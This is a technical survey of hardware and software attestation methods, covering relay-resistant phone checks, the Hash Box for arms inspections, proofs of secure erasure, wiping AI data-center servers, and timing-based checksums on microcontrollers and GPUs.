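The sight scheme detects an attacker's display by the delay it adds. Let d be the time a display takes to draw a full picture and c the time between camera frames. An honest capture takes at most one display interval and two camera intervals, one to wait for the next frame and one to deliver it. A relay has to display the picture a second time:

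- longest honest delay = d + 2c
- shortest relayed delay = 2d + 2c

In the prototype, d was 16 milliseconds and c was 33, which gives 82 milliseconds for an honest phone and 98 for a relay. This 16-millisecond gap depends on the attacker's display being no faster than the laptop's. With a faster one, the gap shrinks to the time the attacker's display takes to draw a picture.

In a longer version, the phone also displays barcodes to the laptop's camera, which widens the gap. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, with a webcam. They ran each version 50 times without an attack, and simulated relays with ordinary digital cameras, each with its screen facing the next camera in the chain.

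| Version | Limit (ms) | No attack: average and range (ms) | Relay: average and range (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 82 | 64.0 (50.1 to 81.7) | 129.9 (110.0 to 164.0) |
| One picture each way | 164 | 127.5 (108.5 to 156.3) | 248.3 (220.3 to 275.1) |

Every honest run was within the limit and every relay exceeded it. But these relays used ordinary equipment, and the prototype seems weaker against a better one. For n rounds, the researchers calculate the gap between the fastest relay and the slowest honest run as

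gap = n(d − c + d′ + c′)

where d′ and c′ are the display and camera times of the attacker's equipment. The gap stays positive against even the fastest equipment only if d is larger than c. A 60-hertz display with a camera that takes 120 frames a second meets this condition, with about 8 milliseconds to spare per round. The prototype's 30-frame webcam does not, because d − c is −17 milliseconds. A relay whose display and camera together took less than 17 milliseconds could sometimes finish within the limit, and adding rounds would not fix this.

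The location and scene schemes took about 0.4 and 0.03 seconds of computation, respectively, excluding the user's steps. Confirming that genuine security hardware was present took one second with a short signing key and five with a longer one. Zhang and colleagues did not run a user study, so nobody knows how often people would aim the camera badly or approve the wrong picture.

All three schemes assume that nobody has altered the phone's hardware or extracted its keys. The sight scheme also fails if an attacker's camera can record the laptop's screen and send the image directly to an accomplice device. A dishonest owner who prepared the room could arrange that, so these schemes are better suited to people checking their own devices than to inspectors.

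The laptop needs a new reference value only when the trust anchor changes. The check doesn't cover the rest of the phone's software, so updates to that software don't affect the check. The anchor would have to measure that software in a further step.

### A token sent to a server behind a data diode

A design from Karlsruhe, Germany, is for checking a server that the person doing the check never sees. For example, several hospitals might train a model on their combined patient records, sending them to the server through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. The diode prevents the server from leaking the records, but also from answering a challenge. The design therefore relies on a small USB computer, the token, sent to check the server on site.

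1. An independent reviewer inspects the room and the server, and certifies the public key of the server's TPM.
2. A hospital has the token derive a set of keys from a secret number and another secret built into the token's chip. It then loads the checking program and ships the token in a tamper-evident envelope. The program contains only a hash of the secret number, so an attacker who intercepts the token cannot make it derive the keys again.
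3. Once the token is in the server room, the hospital sends the secret number and a challenge through the diode. The token verifies the number against the hash and derives the keys again.
4. The token asks the TPM for a signed copy of its registers that covers the challenge. If they match the expected values, the token gives the server one part of the key to the patient records.
5. The token encrypts and signs a transcript of the exchange and displays it to the server room's camera. The hospital checks the transcript and only then sends the other part of the key.

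The camera operator cannot change the transcript without breaking its signature. The token does not have to be fully trustworthy either, because it cannot forge the TPM's signature over the hospital's challenge. This matters because the security analysis found two weaknesses that would let someone left alone with the token take control of it. The analysis also cites researchers who recovered a signing key from a certified TPM after observing fewer than 40,000 signatures. A server with such a chip could produce false transcripts.

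The design's physical security depends mostly on a room that detects intruders and erases the server's keys, but the project did not build one. The token also sent its part of the key to the server without protection, so an attacker on that connection could copy it. An attacker who also intercepted the hospital's part could read the patient records. The analysis recommends adding an encrypted key exchange.

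A software update changes the TPM's measurements, so the hospital needs new reference values and presumably has to load them onto the token before the next check.

The transcript is too long for a person to read, so the hospital needs a computer to decode the camera's picture. An earlier version of the design reported only a 16-byte authentication tag, whose 32 hexadecimal characters were few enough for someone to copy from a screen. The hospital had to trust the token's result, and the token had to erase its secrets if anyone tampered with it. Moving the power cable sometimes triggered the erasure, and the project gave up that version.

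## Fresh challenges and filled memory

A cheap microcontroller may have no TPM, no security chip and no bootloader that its maker has locked against rewriting. But because its memory is small, the person checking it can ask for a hash that depends on a fresh challenge and make sure the memory has no room for anything except the genuine image.

### The Hash Box

*The Hash Box* (Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, 2023) describes a small device for nuclear arms inspections, developed by researchers at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States. Inspectors may want to take photographs at a weapons facility, and the host will want to remove anything secret before the pictures leave. The inspectors then need evidence that the host changed nothing else.

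An SD card holding the inspectors' pictures goes into the Hash Box. The device displays a root hash, which both sides write down. After its review, the host releases the pictures it accepts, along with the digests of those it withholds. The inspectors recompute the root hash on a PC, using these digests in place of the missing files. In a demonstration, the researchers drew a red circle on a jacket lapel in one picture, and the PC computed a different root hash.

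To form the root hash, the device computes a SHA-256 digest of each file, sorts the digests numerically and hashes the sorted list. Sorting by digest means the device doesn't have to keep file names in its limited memory. Checking one photograph requires the digests of all the others, whereas a Merkle tree would require only one per level, but this hardly matters because a card holds at most a few hundred files.

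The prototype has a 48 MHz microcontroller with 128 kB of program memory, which keeps its contents without power, and 32 kB of data memory, which loses its contents when the power is off. The screen shows four bytes at a time, so the 32-byte root hash takes eight pages. The microcontroller drives the screen directly, so there is no second processor to check. The microcontroller is deliberately modest because a simpler system gives an attacker fewer places to hide something. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016), in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, likewise note that inspectors find complex components harder to authenticate. The device costs about $100, which matters because whichever side supplies it hands it over after use for the other side to examine in detail.

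All of this relies on the Hash Box running the right firmware. Hughes and colleagues therefore planned a self-check in which the device, when reset with no card in the slot, would hash its own firmware and display the result. Because of the self-report problem, they also planned 32 switches for entering a challenge, which the device would put in front of the firmware before hashing. They were building a custom board to try this, but do not seem to have published a later version.

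PNNL had used a similar idea twenty years earlier. *Implementation of the AES as a Hash Function* (Hansen, Bass and colleagues, 2003) describes a tool for use when time is short, the only input is a keyboard or thumbwheel, and the only output is a monitor. The user enters a key, and the tool hashes the chosen parts of memory starting from that key. The user then compares the digest with the one from a trusted duplicate machine that used the same key.

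That tool passes memory through the AES cipher 16 bytes at a time, using each result as the key for the next 16 bytes. Anyone who knows the starting key can work backward through the chain to construct a block that leads to any digest they choose. The check therefore depends heavily on the key being unpredictable. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

### Room for a second copy

Thirty-two switches have 2³² possible settings, or about 4.3 billion. A table of every answer, at 32 bytes each, would fill about 137 GB, roughly a million times the Hash Box's program memory. But at the speed Tom's Hardware reports, one RTX 5090 could compute the table in about five minutes by hashing a full 128 kB image with every possible challenge.

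Storage is the only obstacle, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 137 GB. The planned self-check runs only when the card slot is empty, but a hidden memory chip could also hold the table, so whoever examines the hardware has to rule one out. Adding switches would also help, since each one doubles the table's size. With 64 switches, the table would need about 590 million terabytes.

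A partial table of answers is of little use to an attacker. The free part of the program memory could hold about 3,000 answers, so the table would contain the answer to a random challenge about once in 1.4 million checks. The attacker's odds are much better if the inspector tends to choose predictable settings, such as all switches off, which is a good reason to choose the settings with dice.

Altered firmware could pass much more simply by keeping a complete copy of the genuine firmware and using it to answer any challenge. The genuine firmware takes up only about a quarter of the program memory, which leaves about 96 kB free, enough to store the copy beside the altered code.

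To prevent this, the designers could fill the free space and include the filling in the hash. Hughes and colleagues mention filling the space with pseudorandom numbers as future work. An attacker could then add code only by overwriting bytes the device needs to compute the answer.

The filling has to be incompressible. Zeros would be useless, because altered code could supply them during the calculation without storing them. Pseudorandom numbers have much the same weakness if a short program can regenerate them from a seed. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik raised this objection to an earlier scheme, in which a malicious device could save memory by doing more computation. Truly random filling avoids the problem, so the verifier would generate 96 kB from a physical source of randomness and keep it as part of the reference image.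 If altered code overwrote only ten bytes of it, the device would have 2⁸⁰ possibilities to try.

Data memory can also undermine the scheme, because its 32 kB can hold a copy of the whole genuine firmware. If the device stays powered, program and data memory together can hold the full 128 kB image and some altered code. The inspector should therefore disconnect the power before the check and wait until the data memory has lost its contents, because pressing the reset button may not clear it.

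The main drawback for the engineer with the pump controller is that one printed digest no longer works, because the right answer changes with every challenge. She could bring a laptop that holds the complete image. She could also compute the answers to fifty random challenges at her office, print the pairs and cross off each one after using it. Eight hexadecimal characters per answer are more than enough because the challenges are fresh. She would have to keep the sheet secret, since an attacker who had seen it could store all fifty answers in the controller using only 200 bytes.

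### Why the challenge goes in front

The planned Hash Box puts the challenge before the firmware in the hash input. The opposite order, H(image ‖ challenge), would make the check useless, even though it looks equally good.

If the challenge is hashed after the image, an altered device can pass the check without keeping the image, because SHA-256 carries only 32 bytes of state from block to block. A 128 kB image is exactly 2,048 blocks, so the device can hash the genuine image once, save the state after block 2,048 and delete the image. When a challenge arrives, the device continues from the saved state and gets the right answer. The attacker needs space only for the saved state and a little code, and can use the rest of the program memory.

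The toy running register from earlier shows the difference. Its rule takes the last two digits of 3x + 7y + 1, and the controller's four files have the digests 12, 58, 80 and 26.

- **Challenge last:** The four files bring the register to 24, whatever the challenge. If the engineer then enters 35, the answer is 18. A machine that has kept only the number 24 can answer every challenge this way.
- **Challenge first:** Entering 35 first brings the register to 46, and the four files then give 23, 76, 89 and finally 50. With a challenge of 36, the register goes through 53, 44, 39 and 78 and ends at 17.

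With the challenge first, every intermediate value depends on it, so the machine needs all four files after the challenge arrives. (The toy rule is simple enough to have a shortcut even then, but nobody knows one for SHA-256.)

### Objections to software-only checks

In the 2000s, several research groups proposed checks of this kind for small wireless sensors. Some relied on filled memory, others on a strict time limit for the answer. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) tested the idea on commercial sensors and found that altered software could pass. They presented two general attacks and specific attacks on two of the timed schemes, and argued that these weaknesses would be hard to fix.

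One general attack is to compress the genuine code, which contains many repeated patterns, and use the freed space for something else. The Hash Box would have this problem even with perfectly random filling. Shrinking its 32 kB of firmware by a tenth would free about 3 kB. For comparison, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, measured one SHA-256 program at about 1 kB on a similar 48 MHz chip. Decompression takes time, so a limit on response time could make the attack harder. A designer could also store the genuine firmware compressed, which would leave an attacker less space to gain.

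The other general attack builds malicious behavior out of fragments of genuine code. Perito and Tsudik trace it to schemes that check only the device's code memory. A hash of only the Hash Box's program memory would have the same gap. The verifier needs a list of every place on the chip that can store data, including small areas for settings, and each must be hashed, filled or provably empty.

Researchers responded to these objections in different ways. *Practical analysis framework for software-based attestation scheme* accepts that designing such schemes is error-prone and offers a method for doing so and for analyzing the results. In 2012, El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, two of whom had helped write the 2009 criticism, complained that software-only methods lacked concrete security guarantees and looked for a hardware addition cheap enough for small devices. Perito, another of the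 2009 critics, had already worked with Tsudik on a method that doesn't require deciding whether the existing software is genuine.

### Proofs of secure erasure

Perito and Tsudik do not try to detect malicious code. They overwrite the device's entire writable memory and then install the genuine image. For a device with n bits of writable memory, the basic protocol has four steps:

1. The verifier sends n random bits, and the device writes them over everything in its memory.
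2. The device reads the bits back to the verifier, which compares them with what it sent.
3. The verifier sends the genuine software image.
4. The device confirms that the image has arrived, if necessary by returning a hash of it.

The device needs one routine for receiving data and another for sending it. Both have to survive the overwriting, so they are in read-only memory. Perito and Tsudik give the example of the ATmega128, a common microcontroller that allows part of its program memory to become read-only. After that, nobody can rewrite that part without connecting an external debugger.

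Malware on the device can bypass these routines, but it can only store the random bits in the space it occupies. If it keeps 80 bits for itself, it has to guess 80 of the bits it should send back. More computing power doesn't help, and random bits cannot be compressed.

Returning all n bits is slow, so the device can send a short keyed checksum instead. Gil-Pons and colleagues explain that the last bits to arrive serve as the key. If the key arrived first, the device could update the checksum as the data came in and store none of it. As in the Hash Box, the challenge therefore has to arrive when the memory is already full and enter the calculation before the contents do.

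Erasure suits an engineer who wants the controller to be clean from now on. But she has to stop the pump, restore the controller's settings afterwards, and bring a device with a cable, since 128 kB of random data is too much to type in. Erasure also destroys any evidence of what the controller was running before, so an inspector who suspects the owner of cheating would want to copy the memory first.

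The proof depends on two assumptions. The verifier must know how much memory the device has, because malware could survive in an extra chip while the known memory is filled. The device must also have no outside help, because another device could store the random bits and answer for it. Perito and Tsudik therefore assume complete radio silence during the check. An engineer can unplug cables, but ruling out a hidden radio is harder.

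Later researchers tried to send less data and to do without the second assumption. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2011) had the verifier send only a short random number, from which the device computes enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for a few randomly chosen pieces, which must arrive before the device could have recomputed any it had discarded. *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors* (Karame and Li, 2015) sought to reduce the considerable time and energy that earlier methods required of a sensor. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) proposed using response times to exclude a distant accomplice. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presented three protocols of this kind and proved them secure.

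Random questions leave some memory unaccounted for. A device that has stored only a share s of the data can answer r random questions correctly with a probability of about sʳ, which is about 1 in 1,800 for s = 0.9 and r = 71. This is in line with the guarantee Gil-Pons and colleagues give for 71 questions: the device has erased at least 90% of its memory, with less than one chance in 1,000 of a false pass. Raising the guaranteed share to 99% would take hundreds of questions.

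Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols on three microcontrollers, in what they call the first such comparison. The times below are in seconds and are for the fastest hash function on each chip.

| Method | Memory erased | Needs isolation | 2 KB, 16 MHz chip | 2 KB, 25 MHz chip | 8 KB, 48 MHz chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier sends all the data (2010) | All | Yes | 2.4 | 2.9 | 23.2 |
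| Verifier sends all the data (2015) | All | Yes | 2.4 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| Device computes the data (2011) | All | Yes | 3.2 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| Device computes the data (2014) | 1/32 | Yes | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| Verifier sends all the data, timed questions (2024) | 90% | No | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| Device computes the data, timed questions (2024) | 90% | No | 9.3 | 18.3 | 7.2 |

The 48 MHz chip was slow at receiving data because it ran a full version of Bluetooth, while the other two used a simpler module. At that rate, filling the Hash Box's 128 kB would take about six minutes, and a cable would probably be faster. The 2011 method did surprisingly well, but its computation grows with the square of the memory size, so 128 kB could take seven or eight minutes.

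These experiments measured speed on a small scale. Each erased only a reserved area of 2 to 8 KB, and the researchers say their programs would need adapting for real use. They also found no formal security proof for the 2010 and 2015 methods, so the security of the short-checksum version of Perito and Tsudik's protocol is less certain than that of the basic version.

### Wiping the memory of an AI server

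Rival governments that agreed to limit their AI work might use erasure to check each other's data centers. Under such an agreement, the owner of a data center would declare what its servers do. A wipe would help show that a server was not also holding an undeclared model or its data.

Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has begun testing such wipes, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. The firm first considered sending random data to the servers. Filling the roughly 500 terabytes in a full rack, including its drives, would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. The firm chose instead to have each server compute the data from a short seed, using the approach of Bursuc and colleagues.

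The server fills its memory with hashes known as labels. Each label n depends on several earlier ones, its parents p₁ to pₖ:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

The verifier asks for labels at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A dishonest server could throw away labels that are quick to recompute, so the method keeps only those that take many hashes to recompute. The check works only if q, the number of hashes the server can compute in the time allowed, is less than γ, the smallest number needed to recompute a missing label.

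Amodo's test processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so q, the number it could compute in one millisecond, was about 40,900. The firm set γ at 65,536 for the main memory. Secretly installed hardware 1.6 times as fast would remove the margin between q and γ. The margin is probably wider in practice, because the firm considers one millisecond a generous estimate of the time an honest server needs.

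Keeping only the slow labels takes a lot of computation. In the first calculation, the server had to compute about 2,084 labels for each one it kept, and filling 130 gibibytes would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller parts, each with its own set of labels, greatly reduced the extra work. From tests on a server with Nvidia H200 processors, Amodo estimates that filling the memory of a compute tray in the larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting its drives. This estimate replaces an earlier one that left out part of the security requirement.

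Drives are much slower to fill than memory. Amodo filled a 1-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gibibytes, and the average over the whole drive was 160 mebibytes a second. The test took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might shorten this.

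Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives similar estimates for a pod, a self-contained group of perhaps a few hundred AI processors. He expects tens of minutes for the pod's volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, and hours for its drives. The paper cites Amodo's experiments, so its estimates do not independently confirm their results.

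The memory of every server in the group has to be full at the same time. If the verifier wiped one server after another, the owner could move data between servers to avoid each wipe. A server could also borrow memory from a neighbor over the fast links between them. Cankaya therefore says the verifier must either disconnect those links or detect the delay that borrowing causes. To his knowledge, nobody has shown that a timing probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

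A server also cannot erase everything, because the wiping program needs an operating system and drivers to run. An ordinary operating system also hides the physical memory from programs and may move their data to a drive. Amodo built a stripped-down Linux for a Raspberry Pi with 2 GB of memory, and it wiped more than 1,900 MB of that memory and an attached drive. The firm believes it can keep the unwiped part below 1 gibibyte on a large server.

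That would be a small share of the server's memory, and too little to hold a large AI model. But it is about 8,000 times the Hash Box's entire program memory, so it could easily hold malicious software that tampers with whatever the server loads next. The basic protocol can show that a microcontroller is free of malware, but a wipe of this kind can only limit how much hidden data a server holds.

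Other parts of a data center, including the network switches, also have memory that Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe. Cankaya also asks what an owner could hide in the parts of a drive's flash memory that no wipe can reach.

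## Timing the answer

Many machines have too much memory to fill completely, which leaves room for tampered software to keep a copy of the genuine image. Answering a challenge from that copy takes extra work, so a verifier who knows exactly how long an honest answer takes can treat a late one as a sign of tampering, even when it is correct.

Timing the answer works only if the calculation can't be done any faster. If malware could do the same calculation 10% faster, it could use the time saved to cheat and still answer on schedule. Designers therefore write the calculation in the processor's own instructions and try to remove every instruction they can.

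### A random walk through memory

Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues published an early design of this kind, SWATT, in 2004. It checks a small embedded device in four steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge and starts a clock.
2. The device feeds the challenge into a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a long sequence of memory addresses.
3. The device reads the memory at each address and mixes what it finds into a running checksum.
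4. The device returns the checksum. The verifier repeats the walk on her own copy of the genuine image, compares the two results, and checks that the answer arrived before a set threshold.

Malware can return the right checksum by redirecting every read of a changed address to a stored genuine copy. But the order of reads is unpredictable before the challenge, so the malware has to test every address, which slows it down, as Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues explain in *SAGE* (2022).

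A random walk visits some addresses repeatedly and misses others. After m reads of a memory with n bytes, the chance that a particular byte is still unread is about e^(−m/n). On a controller with 64 kilobytes of memory, about 727,000 reads still leave one byte unread on average. After 1.6 million reads, the chance that even one byte remains unread is below two in a million.

### Setting the threshold

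Suppose the pump controller runs at 16 MHz, each read in the honest loop takes 23 clock cycles, and the malware's test adds three. If t is the honest time per read, δ the added time and N the number of reads, then

- honest time = N × t
- dishonest time = N × (t + δ)

Here t is about 1.44 microseconds and δ about 0.19. The verifier can put the threshold halfway between the two totals. Her measurements also contain noise, with a standard deviation σ. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the gap Nδ is at least 6σ, she will wrongly reject an honest machine or accept a dishonest one less than once in 700 checks. The number of reads therefore has to satisfy

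N ≥ 6σ / δ

With 5 milliseconds of noise, this gives 160,000 reads.

| Reads | Honest time | Threshold | Dishonest time | Gap as a multiple of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.023 s | 0.0245 s | 0.026 s | 0.6 |
| 160,000 | 0.23 s | 0.245 s | 0.26 s | 6 |
| 1.6 million | 2.3 s | 2.45 s | 2.6 s | 60 |
| 16 million | 23 s | 24.5 s | 26 s | 600 |

The walk needs 1.6 million reads anyway to cover the memory, so the noise is no obstacle on this controller.

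Adding more reads does not compensate for an error in the controller's clock speed, because the resulting timing error grows in proportion to the running time, as the gap does. A quartz crystal typically keeps its frequency to within about 50 parts per million, which is negligible compared with a 13% gap. The built-in oscillator of a cheap microcontroller can be off by several percent, and on some chips software can adjust it. Malware that speeds up the clock by 13% would completely hide the time its extra work takes.

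### Timing only the checking code

Walking through all of a PC's memory would take far too long. Pioneer, which Seshadri, Luk and colleagues published in 2005 for the Pentium 4 processor, therefore times only a small verification function. Asokan and Paverd outline how it works:

1. The verifier sends a challenge and starts a clock.
2. The verification function computes a checksum over its own code, using the challenge, and returns the result.
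3. The verifier checks the value and the time. If both are right, she concludes that the genuine function is running.
4. The function hashes the application together with the challenge and returns that hash too.

Only the checksum in step 2 needs a strict time limit, because by step 4 the verifier already trusts the code that computes the hash. An ordinary hash function is good enough for that step, and the application can be large.

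A function that checks itself is vulnerable to a memory copy attack, in which an altered version runs in one part of memory while computing the checksum over a genuine copy in another. The checksum therefore has to include both the address of the instruction the processor is running and the address of the data it is reading. An altered version has at least one of these addresses wrong and must fake the correct value, which takes extra time in every round.

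### What the verifier has to know or prevent

According to Asokan and Paverd, the verifier must know the machine's exact hardware, and it is difficult to prove that the checksum code is the fastest possible. The machine must have no outside help during the check, and the method works only on machines one network hop away, such as on the other end of a cable. *SEDA Scalable Embedded Device Attestation* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) calls such assumptions hard to meet in practice. It concludes that a secure scheme needs at least a little hardware support, such as read-only memory and a unit that isolates parts of memory from each other.

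Outside help is the most serious of these problems over a network. Suppose an accomplice's computer is f times as fast as the machine under test, and a message takes a time L to reach it and return. If the honest calculation lasts T, the accomplice can answer on schedule whenever

T × (1 − 1/f) > L

The controller's run takes 2.3 seconds, so an accomplice computer ten times as fast has more than two seconds to spare, enough to send the challenge around the world and back. The verifier could shorten the run, but she would then lose the time difference that distinguishes honest from dishonest runs. Network delays also vary by milliseconds, so she needs more reads to overcome the noise, and each added read gives the accomplice more time. An air gap removes this conflict, provided no second computer is nearby.

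### Proving that no shortcut exists

Doku and Dinda (2025) point out in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* that SWATT and Pioneer are largely heuristic. Their designers could measure the attacks they had thought of, but had no formal lower bound on the work a cheating machine must do.

In 2013, Armknecht and colleagues set out conditions under which such a bound can exist. The memory contents must be incompressible, for the same reason as the filling in the Hash Box. There must also be a limit on how much work the device can do before the answer is due. The proof assumes that the cryptographic functions are ideal random functions, which malware can use only by running them in full. Real functions are not ideal, and someone might find a faster way to compute one.

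Gligor and Woo's *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (2019) aims to remove that last assumption. It replaces the hash with a polynomial, a sum in which each memory word is multiplied by a different power of a random number x:

H = (v₀ ⊕ s₀) + (v₁ ⊕ s₁)x + (v₂ ⊕ s₂)x² + … + (v_d ⊕ s_d)x^d (mod p)

Here v₀ to v_d are the words in memory, p is a prime number, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The numbers s₀ to s_d are masks, which ⊕ combines with the memory words bit by bit. The verifier chooses x and k other random numbers, r₀ to r_{k−1}, and the device calculates each mask from these:

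s_i = r₀ + r₁(i+1) + r₂(i+1)² + … + r_{k−1}(i+1)^{k−1} (mod p)

The four toy digests from earlier, 12, 58, 80 and 26, can serve as memory words. Let p be 101, x be 3, and the two numbers for the masks be 7 and 3.

1. The masks are 10, 13, 16 and 19.
2. Combining them with the words gives 6, 55, 64 and 9.
3. The device starts with the last number, multiplies by x, adds the number before it and keeps the remainder. It goes from 9 to 91, then to 25 and finally to 81, which is the answer.

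If someone has changed the settings from 26 to 27, the same steps give 8, 88, 16 and 54.

The masks make every word of memory contribute a number that nobody could predict before the challenge, so malware cannot exploit predictable memory. Without them, the device could skip a long run of zeros, which would add nothing to the sum. The verifier has to send only k random numbers, yet any k of the masks are independent, so knowing k − 1 of them reveals nothing about another. The probability that two different memory contents give the same answer is at most 1/(p − 1), which is negligible for a 64-bit prime p.

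Step 3 uses Horner's rule. Gligor and Woo proved that in their model of a computer, no program can beat it on time and memory together. Any program that gives the right answer needs at least k + 22 words of memory and (6k − 4) × 6d clock cycles, except with a probability of at most 3/p. With k = 64 and 24,576 words to check, that is 86 words of memory and about 56 million cycles. Malware needs additional memory and cycles.

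The result is called unconditional because it holds regardless of how much computing power the attacker has elsewhere or what mathematical shortcuts anyone discovers later. It still requires known, unmodified hardware and no outside help during the check. A real processor must also behave like the model, in which instruction times are predictable.

### TrustCheckpoints on a real board

Doku and Dinda used a RockPro64, a single-board computer, to build what they call the first working implementation. One of its Cortex-A53 cores evaluates the polynomial over 192 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory, making 500 passes and reading the words in a scrambled order. To survive, malware has to swap data with slower memory outside the checked area on every pass, because the checked area can't hold both the malware and the genuine contents. A Raspberry Pi Pico W, a small microcontroller board, measures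 the total time over a serial cable.

The researchers simulated the smallest swap they could, a single word per pass, and ran each case 50 times.

| Case | Average time | Standard deviation | Delay as a multiple of the honest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9.590 s | 0.185 ms | |
| One word swapped with main memory | 4 ms longer | 0.130 ms | about 22 |
| One word swapped with device-control addresses | 1 ms longer | 0.128 ms | about 5 |

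Honest and attack times are clearly different, but the reported error rates look too low. One detection rule flags the most extreme 5% of honest times, so it should have flagged two or three of the 50 honest runs, but the results show none. For the faster attack, a threshold halfway between the average honest and attack times would reject about one honest run in 290 if the times are normally distributed.

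The faster attack adds only about one part in 9,600 to the running time, so the honest code's running time must be within about 0.01% of the fastest possible. Doku and Dinda argue that it is, because each step needs just one memory read, one multiplication and one addition. But the measured time comes to 0.78 microseconds per word, or 780 cycles on a 1 GHz processor. The loop also calculates a mask for every word and runs a small cipher to find the next address. Gligor and Woo's bound covers the masks but not the cipher, so a faster way to compute the cipher could give malware the time it needs.

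Differences in clock speed also matter on this scale, because in the proposed system the owner measures the honest time on a reference device and applies it to other devices of the same type. If one board's crystal runs 50 parts per million fast and another's 50 slow, their times differ by as much as the faster attack adds. A hot processor also slows itself down and can take tens of milliseconds longer. Doku and Dinda recommend a fixed clock frequency, cooling, and switching off all other components during the check.

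Their serial connection had a jitter of several microseconds, so they chose 500 passes to overcome it. They say a practical system needs a link whose delay varies by less than a microsecond, ideally by only nanoseconds. That would also allow far fewer passes.

More powerful processors make cheating harder to detect. Doku and Dinda expect the method to work on processors that run several instructions at once, because each step of the polynomial has to wait for the previous one. But this waiting seems to be a weakness, because it leaves other parts of the processor idle, and malware could use them to run its own instructions without slowing the calculation. The board's chip also has two faster cores. The researchers' software switches off every core except the one doing the calculation, but malware in control of that software could leave them on. On PCs, hidden manufacturer firmware can interrupt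 the processor at any moment, and the verifier cannot inspect or stop it.

The board has 4 gigabytes of main memory, and one pass over all of it took 29 minutes. A simulated attack added 3.6 seconds, or more than 200 standard deviations. Yet one of the two statistical tests found no significant difference (p = 0.097), probably because there were very few runs. It is faster to check only the 192 kilobytes by timing and then have the code in them hash the rest. But this relies on a hash function again, so the unconditional guarantee covers only those 192 kilobytes.

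### Attesting code on a GPU

Ivanov and colleagues applied Pioneer's approach to Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used for machine learning. The verifier is a program in a TEE on the same computer's main processor. It sends the GPU a checksum function, times the answer, and uses the checksum to agree on a secret key with the GPU. The GPU then hashes the program it is supposed to run, together with a fresh random number, and starts the program if the hash is right. In their tests, the attestation did not slow the program once it was running.

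The checksum occupies all 108 of the GPU's multiprocessors and as many registers as possible, to leave no idle capacity for malware. Nvidia publishes little about the chip's native instructions, so the researchers had to work out the instruction format themselves.

The fastest version ran at 99% of the GPU's peak speed and took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. The researchers set the threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and expected about one false alarm in 200 checks. Adding a single instruction that does nothing, the smallest possible addition, raised the average to 0.4977 seconds and the minimum to 0.4966, so even the fastest modified run exceeded the threshold by 0.2 milliseconds.

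This version does not include the address of the running instruction, so it does not stop memory copy attacks. To stop them, the researchers use code that rewrites some of its own instructions in every round, based on the current checksum. These changes take effect only if the loop is larger than the GPU's instruction cache, the fast memory that holds upcoming instructions. A loop that large left the GPU waiting much of the time, so it reached only 75% of its peak speed and had spare capacity that malware could use. Adding an inner loop raised this to 100%, but the main processor then needed 39 minutes to compute the expected answer. No practical version has therefore yet combined the precise timing with the protection against copying. The researchers think Nvidia could fix this with a small change to the chip.

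They also have to trust the GPU's driver, which runs outside the TEE on a host they assume the attacker controls. They leave moving the driver into the TEE to future work.

A faster GPU elsewhere could also answer in the A100's place. One that is twice as fast would finish in 0.247 seconds, leaving another 0.247 seconds for the data to travel, and a message within one building needs far less. Ivanov and colleagues suggest shortening the calculation until the network delay reveals such a GPU. If the round trip takes one millisecond, the calculation would have to last less than two milliseconds, and an extra instruction would then add only about 15 microseconds. The verifier could measure that only over a very steady link and with much less variation than the 0.9 milliseconds in the experiment.

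### A speaker that answers in tones

None of these checks tells a person which machine answered. Surminski, Niesler and colleagues (2023), in *SCAtt-man*, solve this for a smart speaker by sending the challenge and the answer as audible tones. The owner's phone acts as the verifier:

1. The owner holds down a button on the speaker, which then opens a Wi-Fi network of its own.
2. The phone joins this network on a different radio channel from the home network. The speaker's radio can use only one channel at a time, so as long as the phone stays connected, the speaker has no Internet access.
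3. The phone plays a 32-bit challenge. The speaker uses it to start a hash of its entire code and data, and goes through the memory repeatedly to reach a suitable running time.
4. The speaker plays back a 32-bit answer. The phone checks the answer, the time, and whether the Wi-Fi connection ever dropped.

Each message lasts 2.16 seconds and consists of a start signal and eight 240-millisecond blocks that carry four bits each. The researchers adapted an existing sound format but removed its redundant blocks, because malware could have used them to reconstruct the challenge before the message ended and start early.

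In tests, the check detected every altered speaker and produced no false alarms. Twenty people tried it and said they would use such a function on their own devices.

The speaker's microcontroller has a dedicated hashing circuit, which is faster than any software on the chip could be. But using it leaves the two processor cores with spare time. Malware could keep part of the genuine image compressed and unpack it during the check, and the design relies on the resulting delay to reveal this. If an idle core could unpack the data fast enough, the answer would still arrive on time.

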